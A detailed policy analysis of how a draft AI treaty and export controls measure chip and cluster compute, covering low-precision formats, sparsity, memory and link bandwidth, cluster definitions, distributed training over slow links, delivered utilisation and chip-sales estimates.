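Below 16 bits, a chip can add operations to the training count faster than its rated capacity. The draft rates an H100 at 990 TFLOP/s, but an H100 running FP8 at full speed adds 1,980 trillion operations to the count every second. A cluster of 16 is rated at 15,840 TFLOP/s but can use up the training allowance at 31,680 TFLOP/s.

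The drafters' time estimates already allow for the doubled speed of FP8, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation, which cancels it out. Scher and colleagues make the same assumption when they estimate the cost of training runs. But the two effects cancel only on chips whose fastest useful format is FP8.

For chips with fast FP4, the divergence can be larger. Four B300s have a combined TPP of about 225,000, or 14 H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep them without monitoring. At half of peak speed in pure FP4, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 14 months, compared with two years for 16 H100s in FP8. With 15 per cent of operations in BF16, as the published recipes require, the four chips would take almost exactly two years, so the need for some higher-precision arithmetic happens to preserve the drafters' safety margin for now. A recipe that worked entirely in 4 bits would remove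 that margin, and both Abecassis and colleagues and Agrusa and colleagues are looking for ways to quantise more of the network.

Because of this mismatch, an inspector can't convert a cluster's TPP into a maximum number of operations per second without knowing which formats its chips support. A TPP of 253,440 corresponds to a maximum of 15,840 TFLOP/s in FP16 but 63,360 TFLOP/s in FP4.

There are still good reasons to keep the draft's rule for training runs. A limit on FP16-equivalents alone would give developers a reason to switch to FP4, because the same training would use only about a third as much of the allowance. Under the draft's rule, FP4 makes training faster but uses just as much of the allowance, so a developer close to the limit would do better to use BF16 and get slightly more from each operation. The rule is also easier to check, because an inspector who knows the model's size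 and the number of tokens doesn't need to know the format, which an outside device may be unable to detect. Huawei's simulated FP4 runs would also count the same whether lawyers classed them as FP4 or BF16.

A smaller problem is that the draft doesn't make clear whether integer operations count. It defines FLOP as floating-point operations but bases the count on "mathematical operations", which could include 8-bit integer work on an Ascend 910C. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as integer or floating-point operations, and a treaty should do the same.

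### How the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to count all operations equally toward this total, whatever their precision. This matches the draft treaty for formats up to 16 bits but not for longer ones.

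Companies can use either of two methods. The first is the formula that connects capacity to usage, and the second starts from the model's design. For a large language model of the usual dense kind, the European Commission approximates the total as:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The first method reintroduces the format problem because its formula uses peak speed without specifying the number format. In one worked example, the Commission estimates that a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, at a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation, took 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If the developer had trained in FP8 at the same utilisation, the true count would be 1.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent, but choosing the wrong format here produces an error of 100 per cent.

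The second method avoids this because weights and tokens don't depend on the format. For a mixture-of-experts model, the active weights should replace the total, since the others do no work on a given token. Applied to three NVIDIA models that used NVFP4, this gives rough totals that fall on either side of the treaty's limit of 10²⁴:

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Raw operations | FP16-equivalent, with 15% in BF16 |
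|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-billion-weight test model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The run in the middle row uses the model size and data in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The treaty would prohibit this run under the draft's rule. If only FP16-equivalents counted, the treaty would allow it with approval and monitoring, as long as at least about 60 per cent of its operations were in 4 bits.

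The Commission also decides which operations to include. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Failed experiments don't count, and neither does training a larger parent model that the developer distils into a smaller one. Developers can also leave out the operations used to recompute activations (intermediate results) to save memory. A hardware counter would record those operations, so an inspector's reading could differ from a company's honest report.

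The 30 per cent margin may be too generous for a treaty. A developer that performed 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations could report 8 × 10²³ and still be within the margin. That is tolerable in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings extra paperwork and tests, but less so when crossing it means that a state has broken an arms-control agreement.

### How chips skip zeros

NVIDIA's 2:4 structured sparsity requires two zeros in every group of four weights. The chip stores the other two weights and their positions, selects the matching inputs, and does half the multiplications, which is why the H100's advertised sparse speed is twice its dense speed.

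Trained models don't naturally have zeros in that pattern, so developers have to create them. In the procedure NVIDIA published in 2021, developers train the model normally, delete the two smallest weights in each group of four, and then repeat the training to recover the lost accuracy. This roughly doubles the training work, so the scheme is worthwhile mainly for a finished model that will serve many users. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* lists lower accuracy, extra training effort, and more complex hardware and software as drawbacks. Qualcomm sells chips with dense ratings, so it has an interest in that view. It also cites its own research finding that shortening numbers generally works better than deleting weights.

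Cerebras's processors can skip zeros in any pattern, because each core starts a multiplication only when data reaches it and the system doesn't send weights that are zero. If three-quarters of the weights are zero, the cores could in principle do only a quarter of the multiplications. Cerebras researchers tested this in 2023 on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They kept 75 per cent of the weights at zero during the first stage of training and let them all change during fine-tuning. This cut operations in the first stage by a factor of 2.5, with no significant loss of accuracy on the tasks they tested.

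NVIDIA's newest approach compresses data as it moves through the chip. For its Rubin GPU, NVIDIA quotes 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 for running models and 35 PFLOP/s for training, and attributes the higher figure to "adaptive compression". Unlike 2:4 sparsity, this isn't supposed to require developers to change their models. Using the higher figure would raise Rubin's TPP from 140,000 to 200,000, and a 72-chip rack from about 640 H100-equivalents to about 910.

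### Dense ratings and what they miss

BIS does not explain in its technical notes why it counts only dense speeds, but dense speed has the advantage of depending only on the chip, whereas sparse speed also depends on the data. A chip that skips zeros in any pattern could be rated at 10 times its dense speed on data that is 90 per cent zeros and 100 times on data that is 99 per cent zeros, so a sparse rating has no natural maximum. Counting NVIDIA's sparse rate would also credit the H100 for a feature that few developers use in training.

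The argument against using the dense rating is that a treaty could encourage chipmakers to design around it. A data-centre chip with a dense speed of 99 TFLOP/s in FP16 has a TPP of 1,584, just below the lowest threshold in the US rules. If it could skip three-quarters of the multiplications without any penalty, it would do the work of a chip rated at 6,336, well above the strictest threshold. Similarly, a wafer-scale processor with a dense rating of 16 H100-equivalents would count as a small unmonitored cluster, but with the saving that Cerebras measured, it would do as much training work as 40 H100s.

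Skipped operations would also be missing from the training count. A run that needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations on dense hardware would need about 10²⁴ with Cerebras's method. The two EU methods could then produce different totals for the same run, depending on whether the company included the zeros in its weight count.

So far, the evidence for sparse training is much weaker than the evidence for low-precision training. Cerebras's test used a model with 1.3 billion weights and came from the company that sells the hardware, while NVIDIA has trained a model with 550 billion weights in NVFP4. The most widely used way of skipping work is the mixture-of-experts design, which needs no special circuits and can be built for any accelerator. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, activates only 22 of the 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. A treaty already has to treat such designs as improvements in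 algorithms, and it could treat skipping zeros in hardware the same way for now, provided that makers have to declare the feature. If a state then reported a large sparse training run, inspectors would know which chips' ratings to reconsider.

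## How should links between chips and memory bandwidth enter the count?

TPP leaves out how fast a chip reads its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. US regulators first limited link speed and arithmetic together, then arithmetic alone, and NVIDIA redesigned its chips for China both times.

### Why training depends on links

One H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and a large model doesn't fit in its memory, so developers divide the work among many chips. Most large runs use two methods together. The first splits the model, so that each chip holds part of every table of weights. The chips then have to combine partial results for every layer, which works well only over very fast links, such as the NVLink connections inside NVIDIA's servers. The second gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After every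 step, the groups average their gradients, which contain one number for each weight.

Suppose two servers, each with eight H100s, train a model with 10 billion weights, and each server processes a million tokens per step. At six operations per weight per token, a step takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per server, or 7.6 seconds in FP8 at half of peak speed. The gradients take up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, in a 16-bit format. The servers can exchange them in 0.4 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s link, but need 6.4 seconds over 25 Gbit/s, which nearly doubles the length of each step if the chips have to wait. The exchange takes 160 seconds over 1 Gbit/s, 21 times as long as the computing.

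### Why running a model depends on memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every active weight from memory. That gives two times to compare:

reading time = number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory bandwidth

computing time = 2 × number of weights ÷ peak rate

A model with 40 billion weights stored in FP8 fills 40 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second from memory, so one pass over the weights takes 11.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds. Each token needs one pass, so a single user can get at most 84 tokens a second unless the operator uses a technique such as guessing several tokens ahead. Serving one user this way leaves the chip's matrix units idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

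Operators fill the idle time by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once and apply them to one token for each user. Setting the two times equal gives the number of tokens that have to share a pass before computing takes as long as reading:

tokens per pass = TPP ÷ (16 × memory bandwidth in TB/s)

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Most tokens per second for one user | Tokens per pass to keep the circuits busy |
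|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,840 | 3.35 | 84 | 296 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 120 | 206 |
| NVIDIA H20 | About 2,370 | 4.0 | 100 | 37 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3.2 | 80 | 244 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1,000,000–2,000,000 | 21,000 | Memory isn't the limit | 3–6 |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but could serve a single user 19 per cent faster. The bound overstates every chip's speed because it leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for each user. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens per pass, so reading the weights matters much less and TPP is a better guide.

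Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth have doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow about 11-fold in five years and memory bandwidth less than 3-fold, so an H100-equivalent of later hardware would tend to have less memory bandwidth than an H100.

### The 2022 threshold, the A800 and the H800

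The first version of entry 3A090 controlled a chip only if it had a processing score of 4,800 or more and its links had a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The total covered all inputs and outputs in both directions, except traffic to working memory, so HBM didn't count.

NVIDIA's A100, its leading chip before the H100, scored 4,992 and had 600 GB/s of NVLink. NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but only 400 GB/s of NVLink. It then made the H800, which had the same FP16 and FP8 speeds as the H100 but 400 GB/s of NVLink instead of 900. The H800's ordinary connection to the server adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is still under the limit.

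DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 has 37 billion active weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft treaty's upper limit. To cope with the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage communication. The link limit therefore used up some of each chip's capacity, but a skilled team could work around it. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, a critique of US chip controls, argue that the threshold took too little account of the models that developers could train on chips below it.

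The threshold also failed to catch wafers. Neighbouring cores on a Cerebras wafer exchange data over wires in the silicon, and only about 150 GB/s crosses the wafer's edge in each direction. A wafer with a processing score hundreds of times the controlled level therefore fell below the link threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more then needed a licence regardless of its links to other chips. This brought the A800, the H800 and, as Gupta and colleagues note, Cerebras's wafers under the controls.

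NVIDIA then reversed its approach with the H20, which has little arithmetic capacity but keeps the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink and has faster memory. Gupta and colleagues found that the Chinese technology company Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, using software that spreads a model over many chips while limiting the traffic between them. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which can't refer to peak arithmetic.

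### Controls on memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control high-bandwidth memory itself through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The limit is 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory stack's area. Each stack on an H100 delivers about 670 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², or about 6 GB/s per mm², three times the limit. As with performance density for processors, dividing by area keeps buyers from getting round the limit with many small stacks.

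The control doesn't apply to stacks that a maker has packaged with a processor. So for several months, a Chinese company could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached but needed a licence for the loose stacks. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government let sales resume that summer, and in January 2026 BIS set a ceiling on memory bandwidth alongside its TPP ceiling for sales to China.

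A treaty could also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to check how many chips a state declares. Only a few companies make HBM, and most large accelerators need it, so inspectors could compare the number of chips declared with the number of HBM stacks the state's factories have bought. The check would miss wafer-scale chips such as Cerebras's, which use on-chip memory instead.

### Four systems compared

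NVIDIA, Huawei and Google sell or rent their accelerators in large linked groups, so group totals are more informative than chip totals. The table uses the companies' advertised totals, counts link traffic in both directions, and assumes FP8 for Google's Ironwood pod. NVIDIA's figure of 180 PFLOP/s in FP16 for its rack gives each GPU a TPP of 40,000, about 7 per cent above the estimate derived earlier from SemiAnalysis.

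| System | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Link bandwidth, TB/s | Memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent | Link bandwidth per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs | 182 | 576 | 130 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| CloudMatrix 384, 384 Ascend 910Cs | 303 | 1,229 | 269 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Ironwood pod, 9,216 TPUs | 21,500 | 67,900 | 11,100 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
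| One WSE-3 wafer | 63–126 | 21,000 | 26,750 inside, 0.3 outside | 170–330 | 210–420 inside |

The systems in the first four rows have similar memory bandwidth per unit of TPP, because their designers were trying to supply data to the same kinds of models. Their total TPP is therefore a fairly good guide to their total memory bandwidth. This isn't true of chips designed to a legal limit, such as the H20, which has about 27 TB/s of memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent, eight times as much as the H100.

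Total link bandwidth also doesn't reflect how the chips are wired together. NVIDIA and Huawei use switches, so any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Google arranges its TPUs in a grid in which each Ironwood chip connects directly to six neighbours, and traffic between distant chips shares the links along the way. The grid suits training that developers have planned around it, but the same bandwidth is less flexible than with switches.

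Huawei's manufacturing process is less advanced than NVIDIA's, so it makes weaker chips and links more of them, with 384 packages in a system where NVIDIA uses 72. The system spans 16 racks, too far for the copper cables NVIDIA uses within one rack, so Huawei needs thousands of optical connections. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system delivers 1.7 times the arithmetic of NVIDIA's rack for 3.9 times the power. A country with plenty of electricity can accept the higher power use, and a treaty that counted only powerful chips would miss such a system.

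A wafer avoids most of this wiring but has only 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 13,400 for the GB200 rack. A model too large for one wafer needs several, or a separate memory system that feeds in the weights through the slow external connection.

### When do chips form one cluster?

A cluster limit needs a rule for which chips count as one cluster. US and treaty drafters have written four such rules, which rely on different evidence.

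| Rule | Size that triggers it | What makes the chips one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 US rule, definition of a supercomputer | 100 PFLOP/s in FP64 or 200 in FP32 | They fit within 41,600 cubic feet |
| 2023 US executive order, since revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second | One data centre, with network links above 100 Gbit/s |
| Draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Same location, or more than 25 Gbit/s between hosts, or networked to work together |
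| November 2026 US rule | More than 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries | One data centre, or several "linked data centers" |

The 2022 definition covers a hall with about 3,000 H100s. The 2023 order didn't specify a number format, so companies had to report clusters of about 100,000 H100s if regulators counted in FP16, or half that many in FP8. It covered machines that were "transitively" connected, so A and C belonged to the same cluster if each had a fast link to B.

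Both rules assume that a cluster occupies one place, but the largest clusters no longer do. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes networks that join separate buildings, campuses or regions, because a single site can't always supply enough power and cooling. Google intends to run a whole campus as one system. If a company put 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings, they could have counted as two clusters, each below the 2023 order's threshold, at least when measured in FP16.

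The November 2026 rule deals with this by adding up the TPP of linked sites, but law firms summarise the test for linkage differently. According to Morrison Foerster, the sites must share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same list with "or". Suppose an operator rents 8 million TPP to a Chinese company at each of two sites and moves jobs between them without copying data. The sites are linked under "or", which puts their total of 16 million over the limit, but under "and" they are counted separately and each is within it. Neither summary gives a minimum link speed.

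Chips form a cluster if they meet any one of the draft treaty's three tests. The 25 Gbit/s limit is low for AI hardware, since one H100's NVLink runs at 7,200 Gbit/s. It's also unclear what the drafters mean by the limit. *If Anyone Builds It* defines it as the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts. If inspectors add up every link in a network, 60 servers with 1 Gbit/s each exceed the limit together, but so do a company's unrelated servers in 60 offices. If inspectors measure each pair of hosts separately, neither group exceeds it.

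A single wafer has no links between hosts. It would count as a covered cluster only because the draft's wording is "any set of AI chips", and a set can have one member. An annex should state that one wafer can be a covered cluster, or its owner could argue that it isn't a cluster.

### Training over slow links

Recent training methods weaken any test based on link speed. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sending the others its overall change in weights. In the example with two servers, an exchange every 100 steps over a 1 Gbit/s link adds 160 seconds to every 12.6 minutes of computing, or 21 per cent. Sending the changes in 8 bits halves the added time.

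Several teams have since used such methods at larger scale:

- Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips were computing 83 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent when the team used only American sites.
- Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that it had trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.
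- Covenant-72B, also from 2026, has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, on machines that volunteers could add or withdraw during the run.

By the usual approximation, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. Both would have needed approval under the draft treaty, and Covenant-72B reached almost half the prohibited level. Both results are self-reported, and neither run is close to the size of a leading company's. But the treaty limits runs much smaller than a leading company's, so its drafters have to assume that training over slow links works at the sizes it regulates.

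Someone could put 16 H100s in each of 60 buildings and connect the buildings at 1 Gbit/s. No building would hold a covered cluster, and at half of peak speed the 960 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. The draft's third test, whether the chips are networked to work together, would make this illegal. But that test depends on what the owner does with the chips, so an inspector would need evidence from logs or link traffic. If the speed threshold were lowered to 1 Gbit/s, most of the internet would count as one cluster. Inspectors can still treat a fast link as proof that chips form a cluster, but they would need other evidence to rule out a cluster when the link is slow.

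Memory limits this kind of evasion, because every site must hold a full copy of the model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, gradients and related records. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 80 billion weights. But the draft's TPP limit also allows an owner to keep 107 H20s, which have 10,300 gigabytes, enough for about 640 billion weights.

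### One number or several?

A treaty could combine arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and links between chips into one score. US export rules for computers once did something similar. Until 2006, they used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance, which counted a machine's additional processors at a discount that was larger when the links between them were slow. Regulators replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance, which adds up weighted arithmetic speeds and leaves out links. The Bureau of Industry and Security still used that measure for ordinary computers in the 2022 rule.

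Any score that blends TPP with memory bandwidth will misstate some chips' performance, because the right weights depend on the job. For example, if the score is the square root of TPP times memory bandwidth, with the H100 set to 1, the H20 scores 0.42. That is nearly three times the H20's relative arithmetic performance, which matters for training, and about a third of its relative speed for a single user, which depends on memory bandwidth.

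The blended score for a group of chips can also differ from the sum of their individual scores. An H100 and an H20 scored separately total 1.42, but they score 1.59 if an inspector adds their TPP and memory bandwidth before calculating the score. A state would therefore have a reason to argue about how to group its chips, whereas TPP totals are the same for any grouping.

Separate limits are easier to check and explain, but drafters have to choose whether to join them with "and" or "or". The 2022 rule used "and" for its stricter controls, so NVIDIA only had to lower one of the two figures to avoid them. The same rule also created a category with lighter controls, which covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. The H800 exceeded both thresholds. However, a network switch chip can exceed 150 GB/s without doing any AI arithmetic, so a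 treaty using "or" would first have to restrict the list to accelerators.

Slow links are a poor reason to lower a chip's rating. A discount for them would encourage more chips like the H800, and owners may be able to restore the links. NVIDIA's drivers blocked direct communication between RTX 4090 gaming cards, but in 2024 a start-up, Tiny Corp., released modified drivers that restored it, as Gupta and colleagues describe. It makes more sense to count every chip's TPP in full and use links only to decide which chips belong to the same cluster.

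The case for a separate limit is stronger for memory, but bandwidth may be the wrong quantity for the draft treaty to limit. Capping an unmonitored cluster at the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s, about 54 TB/s, would cut the permitted number of H20s from 107 to 13. That would be strict for chips with so little computing power, since the treaty mainly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models. A cap on memory capacity would fit better, because capacity determines how large a model each hidden site could train. A cap of 1,280 gigabytes, the capacity of 16 H100s, would also allow 13 H20s. It would allow 26 of the 48-gigabyte gaming cards that some Chinese workshops build from RTX 4090s, compared with 47 under a limit on TPP alone.

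## How far do peak ratings predict the work a chip delivers?

Delivered performance is the rate at which a chip completes operations on a real job, which equals its peak rate multiplied by its utilisation. The draft treaty's time estimates assume 50 per cent utilisation. Published training runs achieve somewhat less, and chips running finished models often achieve less than 10 per cent.

Memory alone can explain a low figure. To find the highest speed that a job allows, engineers use a roofline analysis, one of the methods that Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends:

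attainable rate = the smaller of the peak rate and (operations per byte read × memory bandwidth)

Suppose an H100 runs a model in FP8 and reads the weights once for every 100 users. It performs 200 operations for each byte it reads, so its memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s limits it to 200 × 3.35 trillion = 670 TFLOP/s, about a third of its FP8 peak. Better code can't raise that limit unless the operator serves more users per read or uses a shorter number format. If the same job reached only 10 per cent of peak, the gap between 10 per cent and a third would have another cause, such as slow links or poor software.

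### Training runs

NVIDIA and Ascend chips deliver fairly similar amounts of training work per unit of TPP, according to the companies that ran them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei, 2025) each report the share of peak performance achieved. DeepSeek's figure is calculated from the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.66 million chip-hours used to pre-train V3, which gives about 340 TFLOP/s per chip.

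| Model | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak | TFLOP/s delivered per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | 24–27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active weights | 2,048 H800s | 35% | 22 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion weights | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | 19 |

Meta's and DeepSeek's figures come from different models and different methods. Meta's range describes the cluster in steady operation, while DeepSeek's chip-hours cover the whole stage. DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8, so its 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak is 17 per cent of the FP8 peak. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ operations, three times the drafters' estimate. But a cluster that small loses less time to communication, so 50 per cent is still a sensible worst case.

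Utilisation also leaves out failed runs. The Institute for Progress argues that the gap between Huawei and NVIDIA is wider in practice than on paper, because Huawei's software malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. It cites a training run that DeepSeek couldn't complete on Huawei chips. Pangu shows that Huawei's own engineers can train a large model on Ascends, but it is weaker evidence of what other developers could do with them.

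### Running finished models

Before generating an answer, a model processes many of the prompt's tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits this stage, whereas memory usually limits generation. Zuo and colleagues measured both stages for DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per generated token. They compared their results with results for NVIDIA chips published by DeepSeek and by the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

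R1 has 37 billion active weights, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. That gives a rough share of the 8-bit peak for each test:

| Stage | Chip and source | Tokens/s per 1,000 TPP | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ascend 910C, Huawei, as normally run | 470 | 28% |
| Reading | Ascend 910C, Huawei, ideal conditions | 556 | 33% |
| Reading | H100, SGLang, ideal conditions | 469 | 28% |
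| Reading | H800, DeepSeek | 495 | 29% |
| Writing | Ascend 910C, Huawei | 161 | 10% |
| Writing | H100, SGLang | 138 | 8% |
| Writing | H800, DeepSeek | 116–146 | 7–9% |

"Ideal conditions" means that the model's experts share the work evenly. Per unit of TPP, the 910C was 19 per cent ahead of the H100 at reading under those conditions and 17 per cent ahead at writing. Huawei was testing software its own team had tuned for this machine, and each chip ran different software, so the lead may come from the engineers' tuning rather than the chip. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that an Ascend's rating is mostly theoretical.

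NVIDIA's newer chips can be compared through MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit results on fixed models. Entrants may use shorter number formats, but in the DeepSeek-R1 test they must keep 99 per cent of the 16-bit model's accuracy. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists results for its own chips, including four Blackwell products. The GB200 and GB300 sit in racks of 72, and the B200 and B300 are slightly slower versions for eight-chip servers. The TPP figures below use speeds from the Institute for Progress.

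| Chip | TPP | DeepSeek-R1, tokens/s per chip | Per 1,000 TPP | gpt-oss-120B, tokens/s per chip | Per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 7,323 | 203 | 11,634 | 323 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 6,752 | 169 | 12,216 | 305 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,791 | 163 | 13,937 | 258 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 8,661 | 144 | 14,530 | 242 |

The GB300 has 50 per cent more TPP than the GB200, but generated only 28 per cent more tokens for R1 and 19 per cent more for gpt-oss. The difference in rating comes entirely from the GB300's faster FP4. The R1 entries all used NVIDIA's TensorRT software, on 288 GB300s, 72 GB200s and single servers of the other two chips. Counting only generated tokens, the R1 entries reached 4 to 6 per cent of their 4-bit peak.

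These token rates can't be compared with Huawei's because the prompts and speed requirements were different. MLPerf does allow a comparison between NVIDIA and AMD. AMD reported in 2024 that eight MI300Xs came within 2 to 3 per cent of eight H100s on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The MI300X has 1.32 times the H100's TPP, so it delivered about a quarter less work per unit of TPP. It also has more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100, so the shortfall is more likely due to software than to memory.

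The best outside evidence on Google's chips measures performance per dollar. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) tested Ironwood against the B200 and B300 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. With every chip running the model Qwen 3.5 in FP8, Ironwood delivered up to 50 per cent more performance per dollar. Its FP8 peak is within 3 per cent of the B200's. The result gives no figure for work per unit of TPP, because a price one-third lower would be enough to produce it if Ironwood and the B200 delivered equal work.

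Tests of Cerebras usually measure how fast one user receives an answer. In May 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded about 2,500 tokens a second on Cerebras for Llama 4 Maverick, against about 1,000 on NVIDIA's Blackwell. The model uses 17 billion weights for each token, so generating 2,500 a second takes only 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of one H100's FP16 peak. Maverick has 400 billion weights and one wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so Cerebras needs at least ten wafers to store it, even in an 8-bit format. The wafers' utilisation depends on how many other users they can serve at the same time, which the test didn't measure.

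### What software could recover

Memory size is a hardware limit on the work a chip delivers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and NVIDIA reports that it runs some models up to twice as fast. On the H100, the weights of a large model leave little room for the records of users' conversations, so the chip can't serve enough people at once to use its full computing capacity. Owners of H100s can free up space by storing each weight in 4 bits, but they can't add memory.

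The limits on links are less clear-cut. NVIDIA has advertised the GB200 as 30 times faster than the H200 at running models, although it has only 2.5 times the TPP. The Institute for Progress attributes a factor of 2 to the assumption that the Blackwell chip uses FP4. Another factor of 3.5 comes from H200s losing utilisation when a job spreads beyond a group of eight. When each user receives only four tokens a second, the advantage is 5 times, according to NVIDIA's figures.

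That factor of 3.5 may not be permanent. In 2023, NVIDIA marketed a switch that could join 256 chips of the H200's generation over its fast links, but it now advertises the same switch for groups of eight. The Institute for Progress speculates that NVIDIA disabled the larger groups in firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. It also points out that Google joined 16 A100s in 2020 by connecting two eight-chip systems. If a state's engineers could restore the larger groups, its H200s would do several times more work on some jobs with no change in their TPP.

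Ordinary tuning yields smaller gains. According to Huawei's measurements, sharing the work evenly among R1's experts would have raised the 910C's reading speed by 18 per cent. Reading reaches about 30 per cent of peak on every chip in that comparison, so tuning could probably raise it further. Writing differs because most of its shortfall comes from memory and the time limit for each token.

### Other units

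Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also counts in H100-equivalents, but it divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which removes the FP4 premium in the draft treaty's unit. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s in Epoch's unit and 3.8 in the treaty's, while the Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 in both. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 times as much computing power as China if Blackwells are counted in FP8, and 49 times as much if they are counted in FP4.

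Epoch's totals are estimates, because makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different route for each company:

- For NVIDIA, Epoch splits the company's AI revenue among chip models and divides by estimated prices. It put the average H100 or H200 at $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so a billion dollars of sales means 31,000 to 40,000 chips.
- For Google, it estimates spending on TPUs from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them, and works out a price from production costs and profit margins.
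- For Huawei, it combines the estimates of outside analysts.

Epoch could check the first method against a disclosure by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gave 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in the first release of the data. An error of about 15 per cent is roughly what outsiders can manage without the declarations a treaty would provide.

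*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's composite score, which combines a chip's arithmetic, memory and links into one number. The score is the number of requests a chip could serve at once in a fixed, modeled job, where AI agents work through long tasks with 262,000 tokens of history already stored and about 1,000 new tokens in each request. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, one GB300 scores as much as eight H200s. Its TPP is only 3.8 times the H200's.

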